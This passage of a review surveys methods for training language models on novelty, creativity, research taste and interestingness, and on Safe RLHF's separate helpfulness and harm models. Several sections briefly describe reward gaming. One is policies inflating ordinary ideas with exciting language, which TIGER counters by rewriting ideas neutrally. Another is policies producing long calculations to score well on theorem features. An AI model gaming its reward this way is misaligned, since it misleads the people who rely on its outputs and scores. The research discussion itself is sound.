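| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The first filter catches every old idea only because it rejects almost everything. Its decisions barely depend on whether the earlier paper is in the list.

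ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own method, splits a proposal into two or three claims and searches earlier papers for similar ones. A model rates how fully each earlier claim covers the new one. The closest match has a weight of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, so the closest match counts for about half of the total. This reduces the plain average's problem with copies. A second model then reads all the matches and decides whether the proposal is new.

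Judging individual claims matters because most research combines old and new parts. When Liu and colleagues added an established contribution to each of 100 new ideas, ClaimNov accepted 91 of the combined ideas and CoI-Agent accepted 76. A stricter rule, which rejected a proposal if any central claim was old, rejected 57 per cent of the ideas that researchers later carried out.

The disguise test has only 20 papers to check, so it leaves out most of the work of finding a precedent. ClaimNov was weaker at finding precedents. In 160 cases where a conference reviewer had named an earlier paper that anticipated part of a submission, ClaimNov ranked that paper first 21 per cent of the time. Picking the paper whose embedding was closest to that of the whole proposal succeeded 37 per cent of the time. The disguises may also have been easier to recognise because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,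 wrote and judged them.

### Creativity as novelty joined to value

Psychologists usually define creative work as both original and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, correct or suited to the request. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) shows what can happen when a test leaves value out. In the Divergent Association Task, a standard creativity test, people name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. The score is the average embedding distance between the first seven valid nouns. Psychologists treat this score as a sign of original thinking, although it measures the diversity of a list. In the paper, no family of language models scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary.

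Nakajima and colleagues therefore added a cue word, such as "unity", to which all the nouns had to relate. A model's score counted only if its nouns were, on average, closer to the cue than random nouns were. Smaller models tended to produce more varied words, while larger ones stayed closer to the cue, and none did best at both. Every model passed the relevance test, so the final ranking still depended only on how far apart the nouns were. Such a minimum excludes noise but gives no credit for relevance above it.

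Franceschelli and Musolesi (2025), in *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box*, instead add the two parts together. For a request $z$ and an answer $x$, their reward is

$$\lambda_v \log p(z \mid x) - \lambda_o \log p(x \mid z)$$

The first term measures value by how easily a language model could guess the request from the answer. If someone asks for a sonnet, a good answer should be recognisable as one. The second term measures originality by how improbable the answer is under the model, so it judges novelty against what the model learned in training. Because the two terms are added, a very high score on one can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose an ordinary sonnet scores −0.5 for value and 0.5 for originality, while gibberish scores −3 and 6. With equal weights, the sonnet totals 0 and the gibberish totals 3. Franceschelli and Musolesi rescale both terms to balance them, and in some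 runs add a KL penalty.

### Creative preference optimisation

In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) include four criteria in training on human preferences. They collected more than 200,000 human answers to over 30 psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. At least two people had rated each answer. From the English answers they made 42,058 pairs, treating the answer with the higher creativity rating as the preferred one.

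Their method, CrPO, is a version of DPO that multiplies the usual loss for each pair by a weight that depends on the preferred answer:

$$w = \lambda_d \delta + \lambda_n \nu + \lambda_s \xi + \lambda_q \gamma$$

The four scores are each scaled to between 0 and 1. Diversity $\delta$ is the answer's average embedding distance from the other preferred answers to the same prompt. Surprise $\xi$ is how improbable the answer is according to another language model, and quality $\gamma$ is a reward model's score. Novelty $\nu$ is based on how far apart in meaning the words within the answer are, compared with the same figure for the other preferred answers.

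If the first three $\lambda$s are 1 and $\lambda_q$ is 0, a preferred answer with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gives its pair a weight of 2.4, while one with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 gives a weight of 0.6. At the same starting point, the first pair pushes the policy four times as strongly as the second. The weight never reverses the raters' preference, so if they preferred the more ordinary of two answers, training still favours it.

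The novelty score is only loosely related to whether an idea is new. An old idea can score highly if it is expressed in an unusual mixture of words. The record is also a fixed set of answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't grow as the policy learns.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained two small models, one Llama and one Mistral. Adding a score for one criterion produced the best results on that criterion, but this is weak evidence because they used the same formulas for training and testing. Plain DPO on the human ratings, without any of the four scores, gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than GPT-4o and other existing models. Adding the quality score raised quality but lowered novelty, diversity and surprise.

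In a blind test, people compared sentence completions for creativity. The CrPO model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four baselines, including GPT-4o, and the version also trained for quality did slightly worse. The test used only four prompts and had 320 comparisons across 20 pairings of models, or about 16 per pairing. Results on NoveltyBench independently support the finding, since CrPO models gave more distinct answers than any earlier model on the leaderboard. They were also more likely to produce unsafe or toxic text, even when not asked for it.

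### Separate scores or one overall judgement

*CREward*, by Han, Mahdavi-Amiri and colleagues (2025), splits creativity by where it appears in an image. Five people with design training compared pairs of pictures of chairs, cars, handbags, bowls and vases, and said which picture was more creative in shape, material, surface texture and overall. The researchers then had Gemma 3, an open model, answer the same questions about 5,000 other pairs, and trained a reward model on its answers to give four separate scores. All figures in the table are rank correlations.

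| | Between experts | Reward model with experts' average | Experts' type ranking with their overall ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Material | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Texture | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Overall | 0.65 | 0.61 | |

The reward model's higher figures for material and texture don't mean that it judges better than an expert, because an average of five people is easier to match than one person's ranking.

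The last column shows that overall creativity followed shape most closely, so a generator trained on the overall score alone might learn to make strange shapes and neglect materials. With separate scores, a designer can ask for an unusual material on an ordinary chair. But in all four questions, people were asked which picture is more *creative*, so none of the questions separates novelty from value. For example, people might choose a striking chair as more creative in shape even if nobody could sit on it.

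Si and colleagues' first study of research ideas shows a similar imbalance. Reviewers scored each idea on novelty, excitement, feasibility and expected effectiveness, and gave it an overall score. The overall score correlated at 0.73 with novelty but only 0.10 with feasibility, so a reward model trained on it would learn almost nothing about feasibility.

Overall judgements let people weigh novelty against value differently in each case, which a formula with fixed weights can't do. For example, a small departure from convention may be enough in a legal contract but far too little in a poem. Plain DPO's success on creativity ratings suggests that such judgements carry a good deal of useful information.

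The strongest reason to score novelty separately from value is that novelty fades faster. Once a joke becomes famous, its overall creativity score is wrong by an unknown amount, and only new ratings can correct it. If a model scores how good the joke is and its novelty is measured against an archive, adding the joke to the archive corrects the novelty score without changing the quality score. People's overall judgements can then help decide how much weight each score gets, provided the raters and the model have access to the same archive.

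## Learning what people find interesting

Something is *interesting* if it is worth attention to some observer. Novelty can't stand in for interestingness, mainly because trivial variations can be new. Replacing the coffee in a coffee pun with each of a thousand other drinks gives a thousand new jokes, but few people would want to hear more than one. Requiring that the observer can also learn something doesn't rule out such variations. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is new and takes some practice, so the agent could go on forever without trying anything else.

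No one has a formula for what is interesting, but what people write and do provides plenty of evidence. People write about what excites and bores them, and language models learn from that text. People also single out particular work, for example by citing a paper or naming a theorem. A model trained on either source may learn only to recognise what is already famous, which would not help it judge new ideas.

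### Letting a language model choose what to learn

OMNI chooses practice tasks for a reinforcement learning agent that should learn as many different skills as possible. Zhang and colleagues argue that hand-written formulas for novelty or curiosity fail because agents find trivial ways to score well on them. They instead use a language model to judge which tasks are interesting, assuming that it learned from its training text what people find interesting.

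A task has to be learnable and interesting. OMNI measures learnability by *learning progress*. It tests the agent regularly and keeps two running averages of its success rate on each task, one fast and one slow. Learning progress is the absolute difference between the two, after an adjustment that gives more weight to tasks with low success rates. If the fast average is 0.30 and the slow one is 0.10, the agent is improving, and its progress before the adjustment is 0.20. Progress is zero on tasks that the agent always fails or has fully mastered. Because the difference is absolute, progress is also positive on tasks where the agent is getting worse.

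OMNI gives a language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next. It then multiplies the sampling weight of every task the model labels boring by 0.001. Suppose ten tasks have the same learning progress and only one is labelled interesting. The agent would practise that task 99 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent if the weights depended on learning progress alone.

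Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They counted 15 of Crafter's own tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variations, such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world where an agent follows written instructions. The table shows the median number of tasks, over ten runs, that the agent learned to complete at least a fifth of the time.

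| Choice of practice tasks | Crafter: interesting (of 15) | Crafter: interesting or boring (of 105) | BabyAI (of 1,364) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 |

The agent trained with OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks, probably because the skills it practised carried over to them. When the researchers replaced the language model's judgments with their own definition of an interesting task, the results hardly changed.

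These experiments are better evidence about recognising repetition than about recognising interest. The researchers decided in advance that the game's own tasks were interesting and that numerical variations were boring. In further tests, the boring tasks were combinations of two interesting tasks or rewordings of one. Recognising that "gather wood" and "collect wood" are the same task is the kind of judgement an equivalence classifier makes. The language model had also probably read a great deal about Minecraft and the order in which players make its tools, which may have helped.

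In a third experiment, an agent moved around a simulated kitchen while GPT-4 invented tasks for it to learn next and wrote the code to check whether it had succeeded. Once the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The agent learned more tasks this way than with randomly generated ones, but most of the random tasks were too hard for it, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. The result shows that GPT-4 proposed tasks of a suitable difficulty, but not whether they were more interesting.

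OMNI's successor, OMNI-EPIC (Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune), also uses language models to program the environments, so the agent is no longer limited to the objects in one kitchen. Because there is much more it could learn, the agent depends even more on the language model to select what is worth learning.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff (2026) points out in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that systems of this kind use a language model's notion of interest without comparing it with what people select. Mathematics is a good place to make this comparison because a program can list true statements endlessly, but almost none would interest a mathematician. Libraries of computer-checked proofs also record each theorem's exact statement and the earlier results it depends on.

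Gangloff used three kinds of label that people had already given to theorems in Mathlib, the main library for the proof language Lean, instead of asking anyone for new judgements. Contributors had marked 3,205 theorems as the main results of their files. Curators had put some on lists, such as one of 100 well-known theorems. And 1,684 had a name in their documentation, such as Fermat's little theorem. Few theorems had more than one of these labels.

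Each group that singles out theorems is an *evaluator*, $c$. The model describes a theorem $x$ by a set of features $\varphi_k(x)$ and gives each evaluator a weight for every feature:

$$I_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, \varphi_k(x), \qquad P(c \text{ singles out } x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_c + I_c(x))}}$$

$I_c(x)$ is how interesting the theorem is to the evaluator, and $b_c$ accounts for how often the evaluator singles out anything. The logistic curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, but it applies to a single theorem's score instead of the difference between two theorems' scores. The features include the length of the statement and the proof, the longest chain of earlier results that the theorem depends on, and how many subfields the proof draws on. All of them are available as soon as someone has proved the theorem.

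The next table covers pairs of theorems from the same subfield, one that people singled out and one that they didn't. It shows how often each method ranks the singled-out theorem higher; guessing would give 0.5. The AI judge is Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that rated each theorem's significance from its statement, without seeing its name.

| Ranking method | Marked as main result | On a curated list | Named |
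|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| All features available at once | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| AI judge | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and AI judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

No single feature did as well as the full set, and adding later use to it made almost no difference. With the proofs as additional input, the AI judge did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Combining the judge with the features still helped, so each provides information that the other doesn't.

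To find out how much of this interest is shared, Gangloff fitted one set of weights, $w_0$, to all three evaluators together and compared it with each evaluator's own weights:

$$s_c = \frac{\text{accuracy with } w_0 - 0.5}{\text{accuracy with } w_c - 0.5}$$

For main results, the shared weights rank 75.8 per cent of pairs correctly, and the evaluator's own weights rank 78.3 per cent correctly. Chance would give 50 per cent, so the shared weights achieve 25.8/28.3, or 91 per cent, of the improvement over chance that the evaluator's own weights achieve. This share is 99 per cent for curated lists and 98 per cent for named theorems. The shared weights give higher scores to theorems that are new relative to earlier ones and whose proofs are long compared with their statements and draw on several subfields.

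Separate weights for algebra, probability and other subfields did not improve the predictions, although mathematicians often think that tastes differ between these areas. Individual authors do have stable tastes of their own, but the differences between authors are small compared with what they share. Gangloff estimated how each author's weights departed from the shared ones, using the results that authors chose to state in the introductions of 20,144 preprints. Estimates from two halves of the same author's papers agreed four to six times more than estimates from random papers in the author's field.

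The figures of 91 to 99 per cent refer only to the signal that the features can express. If some mathematicians love surprising proofs and others don't, and no feature measures surprise in a proof, the difference counts as noise. The three groups also learned much the same mathematics, so their agreement may come from their education. A test on two other proof libraries partly addresses this second problem. Mathlib's shared weights predicted which theorems from the list of 100 appeared in one of these libraries almost as well as weights fitted to that library (0.769 against 0.778). But they wrongly ranked elementary laws that have names, such as the commutative law, below ordinary results. People presumably name such laws because they use them constantly, not because they find them interesting.

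Gangloff also checked whether fame explains the findings. The AI judge's advantage on curated lists seems to come from having learned which results textbooks and surveys present as landmarks. But on 1,418 papers posted after the language models' release, both the judge and the features were better than on older papers at picking out the results that authors put in their introductions. The improvement probably reflects gaps in the older files, but a judge that relied on memorized papers should have done worse on the newer ones.

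The features were bad at telling a worthwhile result from a trivial variation, which is the task that makes novelty insufficient as a criterion. For 1,467 theorems that people had singled out, a language model wrote dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions. With the most trivial variants removed, the features ranked the real theorem above all its variants 62 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the AI judge and 26 per cent for guessing. Most of that success came from the text before the theorem in its file, which the author had written to lead up to it. Without this clue, the features picked the real theorem 33 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for guessing, and did little better than chance on kinds of variant they had not been trained on.

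These features are therefore risky as a reward. A routine calculation can have a long proof and a short statement, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes only a few lines. A policy trained on the shared weights could learn to produce long calculations, which would be another case of over-optimisation. Definitions are also a problem, because mathematicians value them for what they make possible. For main definitions, features available immediately reached only 0.609, while later use reached 0.677, so an agent may have to keep a new definition for a while before it can tell whether it is good.

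### Turning citations into comparisons

Citations are available in every field, unlike libraries of formal proofs, which few fields have. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) uses citations in place of human raters, in a method called Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. Its dataset has 720,341 pairs, drawn from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair come from the same field and period, but one has significantly more citations.

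A language model, Scientific Judge, reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, reasons in writing and predicts which paper has more citations. During reinforcement learning, it receives a reward of 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. In testing, a prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. The table shows the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter version before and after training.

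| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 78.1 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent on the first test without special training. The judge's improvement also held for papers published after its base model was released, so it can't simply be the result of memorizing which papers became famous. A version trained only on computer science also improved on mathematics and physics.

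A judge can also use fame without remembering specific papers, by learning which topics are popular. A paper on a popular topic gets more citations partly because more people can cite it. In one example, the judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on generating training data, partly because it predicted that algorithms would stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible forecast of citations, but someone could make the same forecast and still find the second paper more interesting. Researchers also cite papers because they used a dataset, because they know the authors, or because everyone else cites them.

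Tong and colleagues tried to rule out some of these explanations. They tested the judge on 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same academic, and on 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, which is good evidence that the judge learned something besides prestige and broad subject. The conference scores also help, because reviewers give them before a paper has had time to collect many citations. But reviewers may follow fashion too, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that citations miss papers whose influence comes late. *TastyBench*, which measures taste by how fast a paper gathers citations, describes this measure as probably flawed.

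The theorems compared within each of Gangloff's preprints come from the same paper, so their topic and authors are nearly constant. Given one theorem that later papers cited and one that they didn't, the AI judge ranked the cited theorem higher only 59 per cent of the time. Scientific Judge reached 83 per cent, but the gap has several causes, since Gangloff's judge was an older, untrained model. Even so, the gap suggests that predicting citations is much easier when the candidates differ in topic, authors and overall quality.

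The second half of Tong and colleagues' method trains a policy, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The policy reads a highly cited paper and writes a group of follow-up ideas. A 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the fraction of its comparisons that it wins.

Three other language models then judged which ideas had the higher potential impact. They chose the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas over the original model's 81.5 per cent of the time. Most of that gain didn't depend on citations, since the win rate was still 73.0 per cent when the reward model was a judge without citation training. Against three leading models, the trained policy won 54 per cent of comparisons on average, up from 30 per cent before training.

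No person judged these ideas or carried them out. The AI-written ideas that Si and colleagues tested also looked better than human ones at first, but not after researchers had done the experiments. The win rates show that the policy learned to write ideas that AI judges prefer, including judges it had not trained against, but they don't establish that other scientists would want to pursue those ideas.

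### Judging ideas that have no reputation

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked people to rate ideas that had no citations or famous authors because a language model had just written them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

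At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53 per cent of the time, almost the same as guessing. After the discussions, when a researcher was strongly confident, researchers from outside the discussion agreed 68 per cent of the time. The final test keeps only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the ratings, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time.

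The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 per cent of the labels, and most of the others were close to 50 per cent. With so few pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so this kind of judgement doesn't seem to improve automatically with general progress.

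Some of the models' errors have little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models' judgments also depended too much on how well a proposal answered its question, although both the models and the researchers were told to ignore this. On pairs of proposals from different questions, where this matters less, Fable 5 reached 69 per cent.

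The human judgments in the test have weaknesses too. Researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before the discussions. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Each label also comes from a single researcher, so a model partly has to predict that person's taste.

The gap between 83 and 60 per cent doesn't show that models can judge papers but not proposals, because the models, scoring and material all differed. Scientific Judge had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, while the models in *TASTE* had no such training. Scientific Judge's accuracy also counts only answers that were right in both orders. Published papers vary in topic and quality, and past citations show which kinds of paper do well. The proposals all came from one model and one field, so recognising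 a popular subject doesn't help a judge much. Models seem to do worse without such clues, but nobody has yet tested a citation-trained judge on the same proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by language models with the papers people went on to publish. Agents built on six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computing and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. An AI judge then checked whether a proposal and a paper from 2026 matched on the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Rarer matches counted for more. An element has a weight of 1 if half of human papers match another on it, and a weight of 4 if only one in sixteen does.

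The 2026 papers don't match one another very closely either, so the agreement among them serves as the human level. On average, the proposals reached 18 per cent of that level for ideas and 26 per cent for cited literature. They matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring them up to the human level.

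A low match could mean that the agents found good ideas that people had overlooked. The agents also had less information, because they couldn't read the new papers that researchers in 2026 could. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked experts to review proposals and papers without telling them which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst, and AI proposals in general were furthest behind on expected success. This suggests that most of the unmatched ideas were weak, although experts from the same community might also undervalue an unfamiliar direction.

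A paper's fame did little to help the models match its ideas. Models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models, which might have had the actual papers in their training data. Training on the 2026 work evidently doesn't make a model reproduce it when prompted for a proposal based on the older literature.

Studies disagree about whether models are weaker at choosing research problems or at finding approaches to them. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat an expert baseline at designing experiments for a given problem. *IdeaTaste* instead suggests that models find the right problems and have trouble with the approach. This difference may come from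 how *IdeaTaste* measures approaches, because a problem can have many good ones and a proposal only matches if it contains one that people used. The criterion for whether two papers address the same problem is also fairly loose, so choosing an interesting problem within a popular area could still be hard for models.

### One researcher's taste

Researchers who agree about most ideas can still disagree when one idea is more original and another more widely useful. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, model these trade-offs directly. A language model scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, importance and generality, and everyone shares these scores. What differs is how much each researcher cares about them. Leaving aside some extra rules for special cases, researcher $u$ prefers proposal A to B if

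$$\sum_k (w_k + \Delta w_{u,k})\left(s_k(A) - s_k(B)\right) > 0$$

Here $s_k$ is a proposal's score on criterion $k$, $w_k$ is the weight for researchers in general, and $\Delta w_{u,k}$ is how much this researcher's weight differs from it. Suppose proposal A scores 3 points higher than proposal B on novelty and 2 points lower on generality. If both weights are 1, A's weighted total is higher by $3 - 2 = 1$, so the researcher picks A. For a researcher whose weight for novelty is 0.5, the difference is $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, so they pick B.

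The method starts from the general weights, so it needs few answers from each person. Seven researchers in quantum algorithms each made 15 comparisons, and the method captured cases where they disagreed about the same pair. Fan and colleagues added the extra rules because changing the weights alone missed some of these disagreements. The finding is compatible with Gangloff's. If one theorem is deeper, newer and broader than another, most people will agree about which is more interesting whatever their exact weights, and tastes differ mainly when the criteria conflict. However, fifteen answers are very few for estimating six weights and a set of rules.

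In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more data from each person and went on to train a policy. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-written ideas, five for each of 400 real research requests. Three language models, which Gu and colleagues also call researchers, rated the same ideas. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each rater to learn that rater's preferences. The table shows how often four of these reward models ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater.

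| Rater to predict | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Gemini 3.7 Flash | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| PhD 2 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.1 | 60.3 | 91.9 | 91.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 | 90.7 | 91.7 |

Each PhD researcher's own reward model predicts that person's preferences best, but the other researcher's model is only 2 to 5 percentage points less accurate. The other researcher's model keeps 93 per cent of the accuracy above the 50 per cent expected from guessing for PhD 1, and 82 per cent for PhD 2. This again suggests a large shared taste and a smaller personal one, although two people can't represent researchers in general.

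The two AI raters in the table also share a taste, but it differs from the people's. A reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings predicts PhD 2's ratings slightly worse than guessing. Part of the difference may come from the format, because the language models rated ideas on separate qualities that the researchers added up, while the people gave one overall rating. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, found a similar pattern with another method. They took 80 pairs of possible next steps from 19 machine-learning papers and asked models to choose between them. Some of the models' disagreements with the authors' choices were stable, and different models shared some of them. If AI judges have common preferences that people lack, using a panel of them, such as the one that evaluated Scientific Thinker, won't average those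 preferences out.

TIGER trains an 8-billion-parameter policy for each researcher, using that researcher's reward model. A policy could raise its score by describing ordinary ideas in exciting language. To prevent this, another language model first rewrites each idea in neutral wording, keeping the scientific content the same, and the reward model scores only the rewritten version. "A groundbreaking framework that transforms how we test models" and "a method for testing models" should then earn the same reward.

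Neutral wording can't fix an idea whose content is misleading, such as one that presents an expected result as an established one. The full reward therefore subtracts seven penalties:

$$R = s_{\text{taste}} - \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k$$

The first term is the reward model's score for the rewritten idea. An AI judge sets the first five penalties, for unfaithful claims, repackaged old work, impractical plans, insignificant goals and parts that don't fit together. The last two penalize wrong formatting and excessive length. Because of these penalties, the policy learns a mixture of one researcher's taste and the AI judge's general standard of quality.

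The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own policies with ideas from GPT-4.1, a much older model than the current best. One preferred the policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17 of 30. Chance alone would give 19 or more wins about one time in ten, so these results are weak evidence of an improvement. They also don't show whether the policies learned each researcher's taste, since an idea could win by being better in general. To test for that, Gu and colleagues used language models, rather than people, as raters and had them compare ideas from their own policy with ideas from a policy trained for another rater. The raters favoured their own policy in all six combinations.

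## Learning safety limits, fair treatment and where to explore

A ranking is often enough for learning taste in research ideas, because an idea can be worth pursuing even if another is more interesting. Safety also needs a limit, because the least harmful of three answers may still be too harmful to give. Fairness needs a rule about pairs of people, because whether a decision is fair often depends on how someone else fared. In exploration, people's feedback can guide where a policy practises without being used as its reward.

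### Separate judgements of helpfulness and harm

Ordinary RLHF asks raters for one overall preference. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is safer, so each rater has to decide how much weight to give each quality. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) had people judge the two separately. Seventy annotators first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm. They then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm.

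Two annotators agreed 69.0 per cent of the time about helpfulness and 66.5 per cent about safety, compared with 61.7 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model, and the safety comparisons train a *cost model*, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

### Why comparisons cannot locate the limit

Suppose the limit is a cost of zero, and a cost model gives three answers costs of −3, −1 and 2. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 4 to every cost, or subtracting 4, changes none of its predictions. But adding 4 puts all three answers over the limit, and subtracting 4 puts them all under it. All three versions of the costs fit people's comparisons equally well, however many comparisons people make.

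Labels of "safe" and "unsafe" can tell the versions apart. For a pair in which people judged $y_1$ more harmful than $y_2$, Dai and colleagues use the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(C(y_1) - C(y_2)\right) - \log \sigma\left(s_1 C(y_1)\right) - \log \sigma\left(s_2 C(y_2)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the cost, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual loss for a comparison. The other two terms are small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones have negative costs. In the table, people labelled the first two answers safe and the third unsafe, and the last column is the sum of the label terms for all three.

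| Change | Costs | Chance that people find the third answer more harmful than the second | Answers over the limit | Loss from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3, −1, 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Add 4 | 1, 3, 6 | 0.95 | 3 | 4.36 |
| Subtract 4 | −7, −5, −2 | 0.95 | 0 | 2.13 |

A label works like a comparison with an imaginary answer on the boundary, where the cost is zero. Comparisons between real answers are still necessary. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, training reduced harm much less, probably because a label doesn't show which of two unsafe answers is worse.

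The zero point reflects the annotators' instructions. For example, one of the 14 categories covers controversial topics and politics, and a developer who wanted a model to discuss politics would set the zero point differently.

### Setting a price on harm

Ideally every answer would cost less than the limit, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that. Dai and colleagues instead maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $\tau$:

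$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \leq \tau$$

They set $\tau$ to 0 in the first round of training and to −3 in the next two. They solve the problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$, which sets how much the cost counts against the reward. They train the policy on $R - \lambda C$, along with the usual KL penalty. Suppose a detailed but harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the harmful answer scores 2.5 and the cautious one 2, so training favours the harmful answer. At $\lambda = 1$ the scores are 1 and 3, so training favours the cautious answer.

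Nobody has to choose the price, because it adjusts during training:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \rho\, \lambda\, (\bar{C} - \tau)$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the recent average cost and $\rho$ is a learning rate. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. For example, if $\rho = 0.04$ and the average cost is 2 above the limit, one update raises $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.52.

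Dai and colleagues applied this to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. They collected new human judgements in each round and, from the second round on, added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1 to 2.5 per cent, though the high starting rate left plenty of room for improvement. People also found the final model more helpful. Its ratings on the standard Elo scale imply that people would prefer its answers to the original model's about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness.

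The researchers also tried seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality at the expense of the other, and in GPT-4's evaluations even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable one. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the right final value has the same best policy. The adjustable weight probably does better because it reaches that value automatically and changes as the policy changes.

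Later work keeps the separate reward and cost models but uses them differently. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that take images, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off as the language model generates text, without changing its weights. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues' group released.

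### When an average hides the worst cases

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit on average cost, and requires it to do so with high probability. This protects against misjudging the average from a small sample of answers, but not against mistakes in the cost model or rare, severe harm. For example, if 99 answers have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −3.46, which satisfies a limit of −3.

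Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole range of costs with that of a reference policy. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a policy's answers stay below. The policy has to satisfy

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\left(0,\; Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\right) dq \geq \kappa$$

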